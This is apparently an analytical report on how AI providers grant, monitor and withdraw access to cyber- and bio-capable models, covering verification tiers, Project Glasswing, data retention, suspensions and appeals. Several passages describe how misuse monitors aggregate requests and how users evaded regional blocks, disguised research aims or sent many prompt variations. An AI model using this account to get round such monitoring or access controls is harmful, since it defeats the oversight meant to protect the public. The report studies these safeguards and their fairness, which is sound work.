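OpenAI monitors Discovery users more strictly than Research users, although Research gives access to more capable models. This is sensible if the additional review tells OpenAI so much about an organisation that it can rely less on monitoring the organisation's requests. Lighter monitoring also means that a poor review decision would do more damage, because fewer later checks would catch it.

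Access to GPT-Rosalind also depends on the type and location of the institution. Companies need an Enterprise or Business agreement with OpenAI. Laboratories at US universities can apply through a dedicated academic plan. A laboratory in Toronto or Nairobi can't use that plan, but it can apply through its university's Enterprise agreement if there is one. Independent biologists can't apply, and approved organisations can't share their access with outsiders.

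There are good reasons to be stricter here, since a pathogen can spread far beyond its first victims, and a university or company usually has colleagues and safety officers who might notice suspicious work. But the rules use institutional membership as a proxy for that oversight, so they exclude careful scientists who have no institution and may admit reckless ones who work at an approved company.

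The biology contract includes terms meant to reduce the risk from insiders. OpenAI asks the organisation to confirm that it has channels for reporting misconduct, regular reviews of who has access, and a named person responsible for insider threats. The organisation must report any suspected misuse or unauthorised access within 24 hours. It must also cover OpenAI's costs if a third party makes a claim over use that broke the terms, unless it is a government body legally barred from agreeing to this. A large drug company probably already has staff for all of these duties, but in a three-person start-up, the person responsible for insider threats may also be one of the few people with access to misuse.

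### Grounds for refusal that applicants can't check

Applicants can find out in advance which documents to gather, which security key to buy and which plan to pay for. Those who meet these requirements still depend on the provider's assessment of risk, which is harder to predict.

In October Anthropic listed five considerations that could make an organisation ineligible for its cybersecurity programme. The first three were whether the organisation's main business was defensive, whether Anthropic could verify the organisation, and which tier the organisation wanted. The fourth was the legal and regulatory environment, including the risk that somebody could divert the capabilities or compel the organisation to hand over access. Anthropic was also more cautious about organisations that mainly served military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

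By December Anthropic had dropped this list from its description of the programme. It may well still apply the same considerations, but an applicant who reads only the current version won't know about them. This matters most for firms abroad, which can replace their API keys but can't change what their governments have the power to demand. The October list also left out which countries raised concern and how much military work was too much.

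OpenAI's geographical limits are similarly hard to check. The company says Daybreak isn't available in every region but doesn't name the excluded regions in that guidance. If an individual's verification fails, support staff can't override the result or explain the checks behind it. Some of this secrecy has a security reason, since a detailed explanation would help a fraudster prepare a better application, but it also prevents an honest applicant from discovering that, for example, two records spell a name differently.

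Country checks respond to a real problem. McPhillips, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, reported five cases in which Anthropic said users had got around its regional blocks and disguised the purpose of their biological research. These cases support checking more than an internet address. They don't show that refusing whole countries is better than examining organisations individually, and a blanket refusal most affects applicants who give their location truthfully.

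Although individuals can't apply for Red, OpenAI says that some may have access "as an exception". Presumably these are people it knows and trusts, and the exceptions may be well deserved. But a researcher with the same skills and no contacts at OpenAI has no way to apply and no published standard to meet.

The contracts give the providers further freedom. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access in its "sole discretion", though the clause refers to activity that violates its policies. The terms of OpenAI's biology programme are broader and let the company take any action it considers necessary to protect its services or its business, including suspending access without a refund and requiring customers to provide new documents to keep their access. OpenAI can also change the terms by posting a new version, which customers accept by continuing to use the programme.

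### Are identity checks fairer than choosing by hand?

The providers can reasonably argue that verification reduces favouritism. A company that chooses its users by hand will tend to choose those it already knows, and can consider only a limited number. With a published procedure, a stranger can apply, find out roughly what is required and expect the same checks as everyone else. In May OpenAI said it expected to broaden access as identity and organisation checks improved. It also says that a commercial contract can't guarantee access to Daybreak, so at least officially a large customer can't get access just by paying.

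The case is strongest for Anthropic's Defense Access. An individual with a paid plan, a valid identity document and a description of relevant work can apply without knowing anyone at the company, which aims to decide within two days. The case is weaker for Red Team Access, which requires a judgment about a firm's evidence, and weaker still for an invitation-only biology programme. As the permitted work becomes more dangerous, providers rely less on facts that anyone could verify and more on their own assessment of the applicant.

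An objective rule can still exclude people for reasons unrelated to the risk they pose. It is easy to check whether a university is in the United States, but its location is weak evidence of how well one of its laboratories is run. Banks have sometimes dropped whole groups of customers, such as money-transfer businesses and charities working in war zones, because checking them cost more than their accounts were worth. An AI provider has a similar incentive to avoid small applicants who take a long time to vet. The European Union gives its legal residents a right to a basic payment account, partly so that banks can't shut people out of ordinary life, but no comparable right exists for access to an AI model's advanced functions.

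To lower costs for smaller defenders, OpenAI invites nonprofits, open-source maintainers and operators of critical infrastructure to apply for Daybreak access credits, which would subsidise their use. The credits could help a charity that can't afford the model, but applying doesn't guarantee funding or access.

Automated checks can also fail for many people at once. By November OpenAI had found a technical fault in its verification process and removed Blue access from the individual accounts affected. It apologised and told those users to reapply under the current requirements, with no guarantee of regaining access. Rechecking the accounts was justified if the fault had let in people who shouldn't have passed, but honest users lost access while they waited because of a mistake OpenAI acknowledged was its own.

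Approval rates would help outsiders judge whether the cybersecurity programmes are as open as the providers suggest, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI includes any in its programme descriptions. A single overall rate wouldn't be enough, because firms that expect a refusal may never apply, which would make the rate look better than it should. At Anthropic, a firm that asked for Red Team Access and got only Defense Access could also be counted as approved, even though it couldn't do its main job. More useful figures would show which tier applicants asked for, which one they got and how long they waited, broken down by firm size and country. Both companies already collect most of this information in their application forms.

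## Choosing partners for early access

Anyone who meets the basic conditions can apply to a verification programme. With a new and unusually dangerous model, a provider may instead choose the first users itself and give them early access, either before a general release or in place of one. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, in a scheme it called Project Glasswing.

### The head-start argument

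Widely used software contains many undiscovered flaws, and a model that is good at finding them helps whoever uses it first. A developer that has such a model before everyone else can let defenders use it to find and fix flaws in their own code, so that attackers who later get a similar model will find fewer. Anthropic made this case in its launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), and predicted that such abilities would soon spread, possibly to developers who wouldn't deploy them safely.

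The argument assumes that the capability will spread whatever the provider does. If nobody else could build such a model, withholding it from everyone might be safer than giving 50 companies access.

It also depends on timing. Suppose attackers will get a comparable model after a time $T$. Early access protects people from a particular flaw only if

$$t_{\text{find}} + t_{\text{confirm}} + t_{\text{fix}} + t_{\text{install}} < T.$$

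AI greatly shortens the time it takes to find a software flaw, but the later steps still depend largely on experts to confirm that the flaw is real, maintainers to write a fix and users to install it. A browser may update itself within days, while a hospital may run the same old software for years. Publishing a fix can temporarily increase the danger, because attackers can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could write exploits for flaws that were already known but not yet widely patched.

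### Differential access

Before Glasswing, there was already a worked-out version of this idea. Differential access, a strategy from June 2025, asks developers to shape access to cyber-capable models so that defenders gain more than attackers. It offers three approaches:

| Approach | When to use it | Who gets access | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote access | The capabilities are modest, or open-weight models already match them | Potentially everyone, with extra help for important defenders | Little oversight of misuse |
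| Manage access | The risk is medium or high, and the developer can vet users and control functions separately | Several tiers of vetted defenders | Complicated to run, and may favour well-resourced defenders |
| Deny by default | The model could give minor criminals the abilities of a state, or find flaws too fast for anyone to fix them | A few closely monitored defenders | Most defenders go without |

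The developer uses the model's ability as a stand-in for risk. It rates the model from 0 (no skill) to 6 (the skill of a well-resourced state) in several areas of cybersecurity and uses the highest score. Safeguards can lower the effective level, so a version with strong classifiers might suit more open access than the same model without them.

Next, the developer rates possible partners on how securely they could use the model and how much damage an attack on them would cause. Companies that make operating systems, security products or widely used software rate highly on both, and a fix in their code protects all their customers. Attackers also often target water utilities and schools, but many of these lack the staff to use an advanced model. A developer might instead help them through their suppliers, or have a small, trusted team run simulated attacks on their behalf.

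Mythos Preview fitted the conditions for denying access by default fairly well, since Anthropic thought that no company yet had safeguards strong enough to release such a model. According to the strategy, a very short list of users can leave other defenders unprepared if an adversary builds or steals a similar model. The strategy doesn't set a score above which an organisation deserves access, and the developer does all the rating, so two careful developers could follow it and choose quite different partners.

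### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Glasswing on 7 April with eleven named partners. Nine were technology companies: the cloud providers Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the chipmakers NVIDIA and Broadcom, and Apple and Cisco. The other two were the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, but didn't name them in the announcement. Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks.

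Partners could search their own systems and open-source code for flaws, examine compiled programs and carry out penetration tests. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, or about $2 million each if split equally among the first 50 organisations. Once the credits ran out, the model would cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic also donated $4 million to open-source security groups. Partners were to share what they learned with each other "to the extent they're able", and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days.

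In its launch announcement, Anthropic explained its choice of partners only in general terms, writing that their systems made up a very large part of the world's shared exposure to cyberattack. Open-source maintainers could apply through an existing programme, but the announcement listed no equivalent route for companies and did not explain why Anthropic had included one large bank and not another.

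On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations based in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) said Anthropic chose them because a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new partner had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access, but the announcement didn't list those requirements.

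The new group included organisations in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). The countries were all friendly to the United States and included France, India, Japan and South Korea, according to TechCrunch's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*, which also relied on the Financial Times.

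In August, Anthropic began to open access beyond its chosen partners by making the cybersecurity abilities of Mythos 5 available to more defenders, partly through other security companies' products. It also set up a $35 million fund of usage credits for open-source developers (ThaiCERT, *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense*, 2026). On 6 October, it announced that Glasswing members would move into Specialized Access, the highest tier of its Cyber Verification Program.

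The original partners gained a lasting advantage. Anthropic tells new applicants that running critical infrastructure doesn't by itself qualify an organisation for Specialized Access, the top tier, and that Defense Access suits most infrastructure operators. To get Specialized Access, operators have to show that they are authorised to test systems such as power grids, and describe work they can't do with Red Team Access. A water company that joined Glasswing in June would move straight into the top tier, while a similar company applying in November would probably get Defense Access, two tiers lower. It is reasonable for Anthropic to maintain access for partners it had already vetted, but as a result, an early choice made with few published criteria still affects what access organisations get.

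### Flaws found and flaws fixed

On 22 May, in the first update to *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that its partners had together used the model to find more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which runs network services for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla may also have put more effort into the second search, so the change of model may not account for the whole difference.

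Mozilla's result largely fits the head-start argument, because the same organisation found and fixed the flaws. But Anthropic didn't report how many of the 10,000 flaws its partners had fixed in total, and that number would be a much better measure of whether the programme worked.

More figures exist for a separate effort, in which Anthropic itself scanned open-source software. Coopersmith copied the May counts of reported and patched flaws to a security mailing list (Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*), and Anthropic (2026) published the November ones:

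| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, but the number without one almost tripled. Many of the November reports were recent, so the May reports are a fairer measure of patching. Even if all 629 patches had been for flaws reported by 22 May, about 60% of the flaws reported by then would still have had no known patch more than five months later. Anthropic normally gives maintainers 90 days before it publishes a flaw.

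Some of the missing patches aren't failures, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. They may also have rejected some reports, since Anthropic sent 1,129 of the May reports without checking them first, in some cases because maintainers asked for the raw findings. A released patch protects only the people who install it, and these figures don't measure how many did.

Anthropic's explanation is that people can't keep up. Maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Companies that scanned their own code did better. In three weeks, customers of a separate Anthropic product used the publicly available Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws, partly because they didn't have to wait for volunteers. This suggests that early access works best for organisations that can change the code themselves, and that open-source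 projects need paid help at least as much as a better model.

Outsiders have also questioned the quality of the findings. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026), who works for VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, checked Anthropic's public ledger nearly five months after launch. Among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers. The ledger listed 202 fixed flaws when the dashboard showed 421. The ledger also contained more withdrawn or duplicate findings than fixed ones, which made Garrity doubt Anthropic's claim that over 91% of the reviewed findings were real. The comparison of withdrawn or duplicate findings with fixed ones is weak evidence, since more than 2,000 reports were still unresolved. The gap in severity ratings is more worrying,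 because it suggests that headline counts of serious flaws may be too high.

At least 18 of the flaws in the ledger had patches before Anthropic reported them. VulnCheck cites a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, that a group called AISLE had found and fixed well before Anthropic's report. Duplicate reports like this waste maintainers' time, but they also support the case for hurrying, since an attacker could also find a flaw that two defenders can find independently.

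The security expert Bruce Schneier was blunter, writing in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that almost nothing had been patched, that something about the data seemed "fishy", and that Anthropic's refusal to release details was a big problem. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold them, since over 99% of the flaws it had found by the launch were still unpatched. As a partial substitute, it publishes a hash of each finding, which is a short code calculated from a text that doesn't reveal the text but lets anyone check later that it hasn't changed. Nobody can tell from a hash whether a flaw is real or serious, however, and the dates in the ledger come from Anthropic's own records.

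### How long the head start lasted

Anthropic's lead over other served models lasted about three weeks. On 30 April, Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had found comparable to Mythos, was already generally available. GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of AISI's expert-level tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview and 48.6% for Opus 4.7, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

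AISI also tests models on simulated company networks called cyber ranges. In one of them, "The Last Ones", the model must complete a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished it in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three. Mythos Preview also became the first model to complete a second range. AISI's tests support Anthropic's claim of a large jump in ability, but not the idea that only Anthropic had made it.

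OpenAI could still block requests and ban accounts after releasing GPT-5.5, so the release didn't give attackers unrestricted use of the same capability. Open-weight models matter more for defenders' head start because anyone can remove their safeguards. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the strongest closed models, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. It described the gap as time for defenders to prepare. Open-weight models may also be cheap for attackers to run. AISI estimated that a full-length attempt at one of its cyber ranges cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a considerably less capable open-weight model.

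The gap closed roughly as AISI's estimate implied:

- In July, the Chinese model Kimi K3 completed "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts. It averaged 17 steps, against 28.5 for the best American models. In a separate test on 41 browser flaws, it never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so for about 20, as UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports. (CAISI is the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.)
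- By October, in the view of Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, another open-weight model, GLM-5.3, had reached the level of Mythos Preview. Its weights had probably been public since about early September, five months after Glasswing began.
- In November, the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that it matched Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June, on three new ranges.

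Defenders had about five to seven months before anyone could download a model of similar ability. Anthropic had predicted in June that many other companies would have such models within six to twelve months. That estimate was about right, though perhaps slightly too long.

AISI's older ranges had no active defenders, so success on them doesn't show that a model can break into a well-protected company. Lambert has argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if the Mythos weights had leaked in April, with more attacks but no sudden catastrophe. He became less confident after "Black October", when a wave of critical flaws was disclosed, including one in GitLab, a platform for storing and managing code. Even then, he thought the evidence pointed to an expensive period of repairs and faster updates.

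It's hard to tell how much Glasswing contributed to that outcome, because nobody can observe what would have happened without it. The lack of a catastrophe could mean the partners fixed the most dangerous flaws in time, or that the danger was smaller than Anthropic had feared. Lambert also describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from a visitor using Firefox. Mozilla's large clean-up in the spring evidently didn't make every Firefox user safe.

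### The case for public rules

Vaibhav Garg and three colleagues at Comcast, the American cable and internet company, object to letting the developer choose its early-access partners. Writing in 2026 for Aspen Digital, part of the Aspen Institute think tank, they propose a public framework called Responsible Advanced Access. It would work somewhat like coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which a researcher privately tells a software maker about a flaw and gives it time to fix the problem before publishing. Before disclosure had common rules, researchers sometimes published flaws immediately, and companies sometimes denied the flaws or treated the researchers as criminals. Garg and colleagues argue that the rules made repairs faster.

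They see three dangers in private selection, and Glasswing provides some evidence on each.

No single company knows all the software that critical industries depend on. Anthropic conceded in June that power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware hadn't been well represented in its first group. Anthropic took eight weeks to start correcting this, a substantial part of a head start of five to seven months.

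Early access may distort the market by giving selected companies an advantage over competitors. Shares in seven security companies fell 5% to 11% when news of Mythos leaked in March (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*). Two of them, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, became named launch partners. Zscaler, SentinelOne, Okta, Netskope and Tenable did not, though some could have been among the unnamed organisations. The benefits also went beyond fixing shared software. Mythos Preview helped one partner bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer, and a competing bank outside the programme had no access to the same help.

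If developers release capabilities faster than defenders can absorb them, they may add to defenders' work without making anyone safer. The maintainers who asked Anthropic to slow down are an example, but their problem came mainly from the volume of reports, and a fairer choice of partners wouldn't have solved it.

The authors want any framework to answer five questions. Glasswing's published answers, before it became part of the verification programme, were mixed:

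| Question | What the proposal asks for | Glasswing, April to September |
|---|---|---|
| Who is eligible? | Criteria based on risk and a visible application process | Critical software; for most June partners, over 100 million people at risk. No application route for companies in either announcement |
| What must participants do? | Handle the model securely, test in a structured way, share lessons and coordinate with peers | Defensive use and some sharing. Security requirements existed, but the announcements didn't list them |
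| How does access expand? | In phases, so that repairs start before the capability spreads | About 50 organisations, then 150 more, with no dates or conditions for the next phase |
| Who coordinates? | Public-private bodies with experience in security | Anthropic, after discussions with partners and the US government |
| Who sets and enforces the rules? | Published terms, misuse thresholds and penalties | Neither announcement gave thresholds or penalties |

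Glasswing does best on phased expansion, which the proposal explicitly supports, and worst on who sets the rules. The October merger improved Glasswing on several of these points because companies can now read what evidence and security controls Anthropic expects and which activities it prohibits, but Anthropic still writes the rules and runs the programme.

Garg and colleagues have an interest in the outcome. One of them is chief information security officer at Comcast, which operates communications networks and would probably qualify under criteria based on the importance of infrastructure. Comcast wasn't one of the eleven named launch partners, although the June group included communications organisations that Anthropic didn't name. Garg and colleagues also propose giving industry councils a coordinating role, and two of them help lead committees on the communications industry's council.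 These interests don't make their criticism wrong, but a council of large operators might overlook small software projects just as easily as Anthropic overlooked water companies.

The comparison with disclosure also has limits. A 90-day deadline can apply to every software maker at once, while early access means choosing some companies over their competitors. And disclosure rules developed over many years, starting in the late 1980s. A developer with five months before its rivals catch up can't wait for a new international standard, so the framework would have to be in place before the next such model arrives.

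### Speed and secrecy

Anthropic could reply that an open competition in April would have wasted much of the head start. It could check 50 well-known organisations quickly, whereas thousands of applications would have taken staff and time. Thieves could also have used a full list of partners to find out which companies had access to the model. Details of the flaws had to stay secret until someone fixed them.

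These are good reasons for starting with a small group and for withholding some names, but they don't explain why Anthropic couldn't publish its security requirements or its grounds for choosing between similar companies. Garg and colleagues don't ask for technical details, and they accept that some organisations should get access before others. Speed is also a weaker excuse in June than in April, because by June Anthropic had had two months to write the criteria down.

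Governments and regulators outside the first group also had concerns. When Anthropic expanded the programme, CyberScoop reported that governments and financial institutions were reviewing the risks from the model. Two days later, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that financial regulators were seeking more information about frontier AI. They had a practical reason to ask, because regulators can't easily judge which banks are exposed without knowing which ones have had a chance to test their systems.

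Anthropic could have addressed much of this by letting an outside reviewer see the full list in confidence and check it against written criteria. At the launch it suggested that an independent body of companies and governments might eventually be best placed to do such work. Six months later it moved Glasswing into its own verification programme instead.

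## Logging, suspension and appeal

When a provider approves a security firm for a less restricted tier, it switches off checks that would otherwise block dangerous requests. It then relies largely on its records of the firm's activity to detect misuse. Those records can reveal an attacker, but they can also contain a law firm's privileged documents, and a provider that misreads them can cut off an honest customer.

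### What providers keep, and why

By default, OpenAI logs the traffic on its API (the interface through which a customer's software calls a model) and keeps the logs for up to 30 days. The logs may include prompts, answers and classifier results. OpenAI can keep them longer if the law requires it, or if OpenAI considers this reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people.

Anthropic's 30-day rule for its Mythos and Fable models took effect in June 2026. Consumers saw no change, because Anthropic already stored their conversations. The rule affected businesses with zero data retention, an arrangement under which the provider does not store a customer's requests and answers. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* pointed out that a business with such an agreement lost its protection for any traffic it sent to these models and couldn't opt out.

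Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives examples of attacks that no single request would reveal. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one works. An espionage or extortion campaign can also consist of steps that each look harmless. In September, Anthropic described an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which one AI agent delegated attack tasks to others and kept stolen passwords and keys from one session to the next.

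A small calculation shows how much a provider gains by looking at requests together. Suppose, as an invented example, that there is one attacker for every 10,000 honest customers, and that a certain kind of request is 1.5 times as common from attackers as from everyone else. If each request counts as independent evidence, the odds that a customer who has sent $n$ of them is an attacker are

$$\frac{1.5^n}{10{,}000}.$$

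A provider can learn almost nothing from one request. After 20 requests, the customer has about a 25% chance of being an attacker, and after 30, about 95%. A provider that discards each request after answering it can't combine this evidence. But these figures assume that requests are independent, and real ones aren't. An honest penetration tester also sends the same kind of request day after day, so a system that multiplied the evidence would lead the provider to accuse people it had approved for this work.

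Anthropic requires data retention for everyone in its Cyber Verification Program, but organisations already exempt from retention on the Fable or Mythos models can keep their exemption for internal work. Bedrock, Amazon's service for running other companies' models, doesn't yet support the human review of automated flags that the programme normally requires. For now, Anthropic therefore admits only exempt organisations through Bedrock and turns away those that would have accepted more monitoring. OpenAI decides on access and retention separately, so approval for its Daybreak tiers doesn't include zero data retention.

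Anthropic's employees can't read retained conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can read them through a controlled procedure, for example after an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires Anthropic to keep it.

### Zero retention and storage that the customer controls

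These limits on who can read the data are not enough for some businesses. Banks, law firms and drug companies told Anthropic that their own rules govern who may see privileged legal material or drug-safety reports. A company that adds another holder of sensitive data may also have to notify all its clients and change its contracts.

Zero data retention agreements mostly solve this problem, but they have exceptions. Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers to enforce its policies. OpenAI keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, and staff review them. OpenAI can also deny a customer zero retention for particular models after giving written notice. It may then store the customer's conversations in encrypted form and bar people from reading them unless the law requires it. It can instead let staff read whatever its classifiers flag if it considers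 this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks.

In August 2026 OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across requests without giving OpenAI staff access to them. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted it with Anthropic's 30-day rule. Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a similar system, designed with more than 100 customers. Pogorelec's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) reported that Anthropic opened the system as a public beta in November.

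| Arrangement | Where conversations stay | Which people may read them | What the automated checks can find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's ordinary retention | With Anthropic or its cloud partner, normally for 30 days | A small group of approved reviewers | Patterns across requests, sessions and accounts |
| Zero data retention | Nowhere at the provider once it has processed the request | Nobody at the provider | Mainly misuse that is visible in a single request |
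| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | In the customer's own cloud storage, under the customer's keys | The customer's staff | Patterns across a rolling window of the customer's traffic |
| OpenAI's Private Safety Processing with zero retention | On the customer's infrastructure, or with OpenAI under the customer's keys | Nobody at OpenAI | Patterns across related requests |

With Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, Anthropic's software searches the stored conversations for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and for stolen credentials. When it finds something, it creates a "Safety Case", which contains no prompts or answers, for the customer's security team to investigate. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's cloud, the cloud company, rather than Anthropic, runs the safeguards. Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, but customers pay their cloud provider for the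 storage.

Customers give up much less confidentiality than with ordinary retention, but they still give up some because the provider's software reads everything. How much safety is lost depends on who the attacker is. If a thief has stolen an employee's key, or an AI agent has started breaking into the customer's own databases, the customer has good reason to act on the alert. If the customer itself is the attacker, Anthropic's alert warns it that its activity has been flagged. Anthropic says the customer's people "take it from there" after a flag, but its announcement doesn't describe what happens if they do nothing. OpenAI's version seems stronger here because OpenAI itself receives a narrowly defined safety signal. Both systems may also have trouble with an attack spread over several customers, since each customer's records are stored separately under separate keys.

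This risk is probably acceptable for large banks, which Anthropic knows well and regulators supervise, but it would be a bad arrangement for anonymous customers. Eligible organisations can use the Fable models with zero data retention for internal work until the new system reaches them. Anthropic's *Covered Models* allows the company to change or withdraw that interim arrangement, so a bank that builds on it has no firm right to it.

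### How OpenAI suspends a customer

Suppose a company runs a programming assistant on OpenAI's API for 5,000 people, and one of them starts asking it to break into other people's servers. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes what happens next if the assistant uses a model that OpenAI rates High or Critical for cybersecurity.

OpenAI's systems look for suspicious activity in a customer company's traffic. If the activity passes certain thresholds, which OpenAI doesn't specify, OpenAI may temporarily revoke access to the model and return the "cyber_policy" error. If the company has labelled each end user's requests with a code called a safety identifier, OpenAI can suspend just the one user, after human review and warnings. Otherwise, OpenAI may suspend the whole organisation, and everyone else who uses the company's assistant loses it too. OpenAI mentions human review and warnings only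 for suspensions of individual users, although wrongly suspending an organisation does far more damage.

For customers with zero data retention, OpenAI also blocks individual requests, sometimes partway through an answer. Suspensions last seven days. A customer that thinks OpenAI has made a mistake and can't wait that long has to contact support.

OpenAI's general API process also has a seven-day period, but it comes before suspension. If an organisation repeatedly reaches a high risk level, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. It cuts off access only if the risky requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days later. This is much fairer to the organisation, which has time to find the user responsible, but it is also riskier because a real attacker may get the same week.

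For individual end users, the general process can be harsher than the cybersecurity rules. When OpenAI is highly confident that someone has violated its policies, it completely blocks that person's identifier from its models and "cannot currently unblock" it. This currently applies to biological or chemical activity. A student blocked by mistake while using a chemistry tutoring app may have no OpenAI account and not know that OpenAI made the decision. The app's developer could help by assigning the student a new identifier, but that would go against OpenAI's advice to stop blocked users from opening new accounts.

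### Reapplying, reporting and appealing

A firm refused entry to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program can reapply after seven days, which helps if it has since found a missing certificate. Reapplying helps much less if the firm believes Anthropic misjudged the original evidence, because a new application doesn't establish whether the old decision was wrong. The programme's published rules include no appeal procedure for members whose access Anthropic narrows or withdraws. An approved firm could lose its main tool in the middle of a job for a client and have no option but to apply again.

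A report of a false positive isn't an appeal either, since it may improve the classifier without changing anything for the customer who sent it. Anthropic's account trust signals are even harder to contest, because a customer with a poor record might notice only more frequent blocks and not know that they have a low rating to appeal.

For bans, both companies do have appeals. OpenAI puts an appeal link in its emails about warnings, suspensions and closures. Anthropic publishes half-yearly counts of its bans and appeals. Anthropic (2026) reported 1.45 million bans for the second half of 2025, about twice the number that Anthropic (2025) gave for the first half. In an earlier update, Anthropic (2025) covered late 2024:

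| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned, as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |

The last column is some evidence that Anthropic's bans are usually right, but Anthropic also decided the appeals, so a systematic mistake in its policy would survive both stages. The figures don't give an overall error rate either, because more than 94% of banned users in each period didn't appeal. If the unappealed bans of late 2025 had been mistaken as often as appeals succeeded, Anthropic would have wrongly banned about 47,000 accounts in those six months. The real number is probably lower, because spammers and fraudsters have less reason to appeal than honest customers.

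The counts also combine every kind of violation, so figures for security professionals can't be separated out. They end in December 2025, before either company's current access tiers existed.

### Measuring the procedures against ordinary fairness

A public authority that revokes a licence normally has to notify the holder, give reasons, disclose its evidence, allow an appeal to somebody independent and decide within a reasonable time. Private companies mostly don't owe their customers these protections, but they are a sensible standard for a decision that can stop another business from working.

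OpenAI does fairly well at giving notice. API customers get an error code and often an email, and organisations can have safety alerts sent automatically to their own servers. Its general policy is weaker than this practice, since OpenAI says only that it "may notify you with details and reasons".

It does worse at giving reasons, at least in the cases that users have made public. In *My Pro 5x Account Received a False “Cyber Abuse” Warning Email*, the subscriber horiyuko157 reported receiving a warning after ordinary work on web pages. The email didn't specify which activity had caused the warning. Someone replying on OpenAI's forum guessed that an editing program the subscriber had built might have resembled misuse, and recommended an appeal, but cautioned that details of the detection might not be available even then. Users who don't know which activity was flagged can't rebut the accusation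 or avoid repeating the offence.

In *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a recruiter for security jobs described losing a ChatGPT account after pasting in candidates' CVs. The CVs could plausibly have caused a false positive, because a professional hacker's CV is full of attack techniques. OpenAI rejected the appeal with a standard message and said it would consider no more requests. The recruiter concluded that no human had looked at the case. A standard message doesn't prove that, since human reviewers send them too, but OpenAI gave the recruiter no better evidence of whether anyone had.

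Access to the evidence matters most when somebody else may have used the account. *Company API account wrongly deactivated over a child-safety flag* says that the company had used the API only for three small demonstrations on its website and suspected that a thief had used one of its keys. Its appeal failed. The time of the flagged requests, the key used and the internet address they came from could have largely settled the question. All three reports give only the user's side, and OpenAI's evidence might show that it was right in every case. The reports are better evidence of what users receive from the process than of how often it goes wrong.

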